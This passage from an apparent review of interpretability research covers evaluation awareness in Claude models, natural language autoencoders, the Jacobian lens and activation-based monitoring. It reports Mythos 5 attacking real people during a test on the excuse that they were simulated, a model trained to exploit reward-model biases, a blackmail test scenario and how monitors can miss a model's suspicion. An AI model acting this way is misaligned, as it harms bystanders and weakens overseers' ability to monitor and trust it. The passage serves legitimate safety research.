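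For Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from late 2026, Anthropic used a stricter measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The criticism is fair because a readout can link suspicion to a choice, but only an experiment that removes the suspicion can show whether the model would have chosen differently.

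The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in its own tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is consistent with the 43%, because the two figures come from different tests and a model can consider that it is being tested without acting on the idea. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected.

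A mistaken belief about a test can also be dangerous. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. A monitor could therefore correctly detect "this is a simulation" in the model's reasoning, but that thought may have been an excuse for the attack rather than its cause.

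### Turning an activation into a paragraph

Probes and steering require researchers to choose a property in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to get a readable description of a model's activations without choosing one. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

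The first, the *verbalizer*, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe an activation. One token in that prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers replace its vector with the activation *h*. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs, *z*. The second model, the *reconstructor*, has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It reads *z*, without seeing *h* or the original text, and produces a vector ĥ. Training tries to minimise

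error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to bring ĥ closer to *h*. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours the ones that give the smallest reconstruction error.

If the researchers skip straight to this stage, the verbalizer produces nonsense, because it has never met a middle-layer activation where a word should be. They therefore train both models first on summaries of text snippets written by Claude Opus 4.5. They measure progress by the share of variance explained,

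1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄ and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the share is 0.7. The summaries alone gave between 0.3 and 0.4, and the full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

Not choosing a property first helped researchers find a change in a model's view of the user that nobody had thought to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five such conversations, the descriptions kept mentioning the language the model would switch to and hardly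 mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

A natural language autoencoder can also connect several odd behaviours to one assumption. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. Sparse autoencoder features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions labelled these habits as known biases of the scoring system, although its training texts never mentioned those biases. But this autoencoder had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the biases, and a version trained on a later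 layer did not produce the general label.

### Accurate vectors, false sentences

A description can be false even when the reconstruction is good, because the training objective rewards only the accuracy of the reconstructed vector. The two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the training on summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. To check the final versions for a subtler code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

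The verbalizer's explanations can be false even when their words carry their ordinary meaning. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned. The training objective may penalize such an error only slightly, since the name of a related chronicle could lead the reconstructor to nearly the right vector. The researchers tested this by deleting claims one at a time. Removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but removing a false claim related to the text also did more harm than removing an unrelated one. Both patterns were noisy. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training, while the reconstruction improved.

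Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. Anyone can check these claims by reading the text, but nobody can check a claim about what the model suspects that way. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer from a description of blackmail emails that a test was likely, even if the original model had not.

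### Checking for unspoken suspicion in Opus 4.6

In Anthropic's blackmail test, Opus 4.6 receives information that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, it declined to blackmail him and did not mention being tested, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure such cases, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated a description for each token, and had a grader look for references to a test. References to a task's format, such as "Indian chemistry exam format", did not count. The grader agreed with human labels on 97% of 186 descriptions.

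A transcript was marked as aware if just one of its 50 descriptions matched, so the measure is sensitive to rare errors. If one description in a thousand wrongly referred to a test, and the errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be marked by mistake (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). With one error in a hundred, about 39% would be.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not directly observe what the model believed, so they changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the measure changed accordingly.

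| What they changed | Result |
|---|---|
| tests compared with real use | above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and 4% on internal coding sessions |
| steering towards or away from awareness of a test | rose and fell as expected on all six tests |
| more realistic wording of the prompts | equal or lower on all eleven tests, with several differences within noise |

On seven of the ten tests in the first row, the model never mentioned being tested. These results are good evidence that the descriptions contain information missing from the model's words, but weaker evidence that this information is a belief. The 4% came from two coding sessions out of 50, and both were about designing evaluations, so a change of topic was enough to trigger the measure. In the second check, the steering vector came from comparing a prompt stating that the model was being tested with a matched control. Adding the vector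 could make the descriptions mention tests simply because it contains the concept of being tested.

The third check changes wording and belief together. In one example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. If the measure fell, it could be because the model no longer suspected a test or because the lettered options were gone. A stronger check would keep the question the same and change only earlier evidence about who was asking and why.

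The measure also missed suspicion that the model had put into words. On the blackmail test, it detected awareness less often than a grader who read the transcripts. Random sampling explains part of this, since the relevant passage was a small part of a long response. But even at tokens right next to the passage, the descriptions did not mention a test. This is a serious problem for timing, because a monitor could read an activation a few words away from an explicit statement of suspicion and detect nothing. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes anything.

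They had better evidence of cause in a small experiment. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description at one token, rebuilt both versions with the reconstructor, and took the difference:

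Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description).

Adding a multiple of Δ at that token made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. Nothing in the edit referred to odd numbers, so the intervention seems to have changed how the model interpreted the rule. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not recur when the researchers used the public version of the model.

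### Reading words with the Jacobian lens

A simpler tool, the *Jacobian lens*, produces single words instead of paragraphs. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It is meant to find concepts that a model could put into words and use in deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares these concepts to the small part of human brain activity that people can consciously access.

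A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Each entry gives the effect of a tiny change in one number of a middle-layer activation on one number of the model's final vector. These effects differ from text to text, so the lens averages the tables over a large number of token positions to get one matrix J for each layer. As *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains, the lens applies this matrix to an activation and then uses the model's own last steps to convert the result into scores for words:

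scores = U · norm(J h),

where norm is the model's final rescaling and U turns a final vector into a score for every token. If "test" scored highly while the model was reading Kyle's emails, that activation would tend to make the model more likely to say "test", even if it was about to write something else.

Averaging can go wrong when a few positions give extreme values. Suppose one entry of the table is 0.8 at one position, 1.0 at another and −6.0 at a third. The average is −1.4, so the lens would get the direction of the effect wrong, whereas the first two alone average 0.9. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) published an improved version, the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, calculates a separate matrix for each group, and combines the matrices using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the groups that give poor readouts. The J++ lens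 also uses a different method for tracing effects back through the layers and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. They present this work as preliminary.

Hugging Face's *J-Space* credits the original paper with testing whether a representation has a causal role and whether the model uses the same one in different contexts, neither of which a list of suggestive words can establish. The lens may still not show what the model has concluded. "Test" could score highly whether the model had concluded that it was being tested or that it was not, much as the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in both of Chalmers's examples. A natural language autoencoder can express the difference in a sentence, but it may make the sentence up.

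### Why two laboratories changed course

These tools do not explain how a model computes its answers, which was once the field's main ambition. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the past year. It now chooses problems that bear directly on the safe development of highly capable AI and judges its progress by experiments. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued that, in the example of Sonnet 4.5, simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. Nanda was also the first author of the grokking study, one of the most complete accounts of a circuit.

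A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into components, but this proved difficult, while translating activations into text was proving tractable. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because written reasoning is becoming less dependable. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers also need to explain specific incidents, which often means finding out how a model understood its situation when it acted.

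OpenAI and Anthropic both now use activations to monitor models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes OpenAI's internal system, which starts with activation probes, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and human responders. Probes suit the first layer because they take little compute. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Anthropic is using tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitors in production. Lindsey thinks they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is consistent with the false claims and missed suspicions in Opus 4.6.

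### The case for continuing with circuits

Critics of the change argue that practical tests will crowd out understanding. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, interpretability methods take more resources than observing a model's behaviour, and if researchers judge both by the same short-term results, only the work that does better on those results will survive. The essay considers natural language autoencoders a failure because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a sentence, and the sentence may be invented. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues more broadly that the most important discoveries are nearly impossible to justify in advance by their uses. Newton, for example, could not have predicted the uses of mechanics before he invented it.

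That argument would support almost any basic research, and the circuits in earlier sections were often hard to pin down. A more specific argument is that mechanistic methods can find information that a model cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a planted trigger that these methods can detect but the model may be unable to describe. A new frame could also be detectable but impossible for the model to describe, particularly if it were a different way of calculating rather than a different opinion. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method describes only what an activation contains at one point, not how the model combines representations across layers or which algorithm it uses.

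Circuit methods can also test a verbalizer's explanation. In one audit, researchers had Opus 4.6 solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned deception at the token where the model gave its answer, which might suggest that it had planned to mislead the user. They also suggested that the model had worked out 491 before the tool ran. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output, supported the second account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was reading the question, and it outweighed the feature for the tool's 92 when the model answered.
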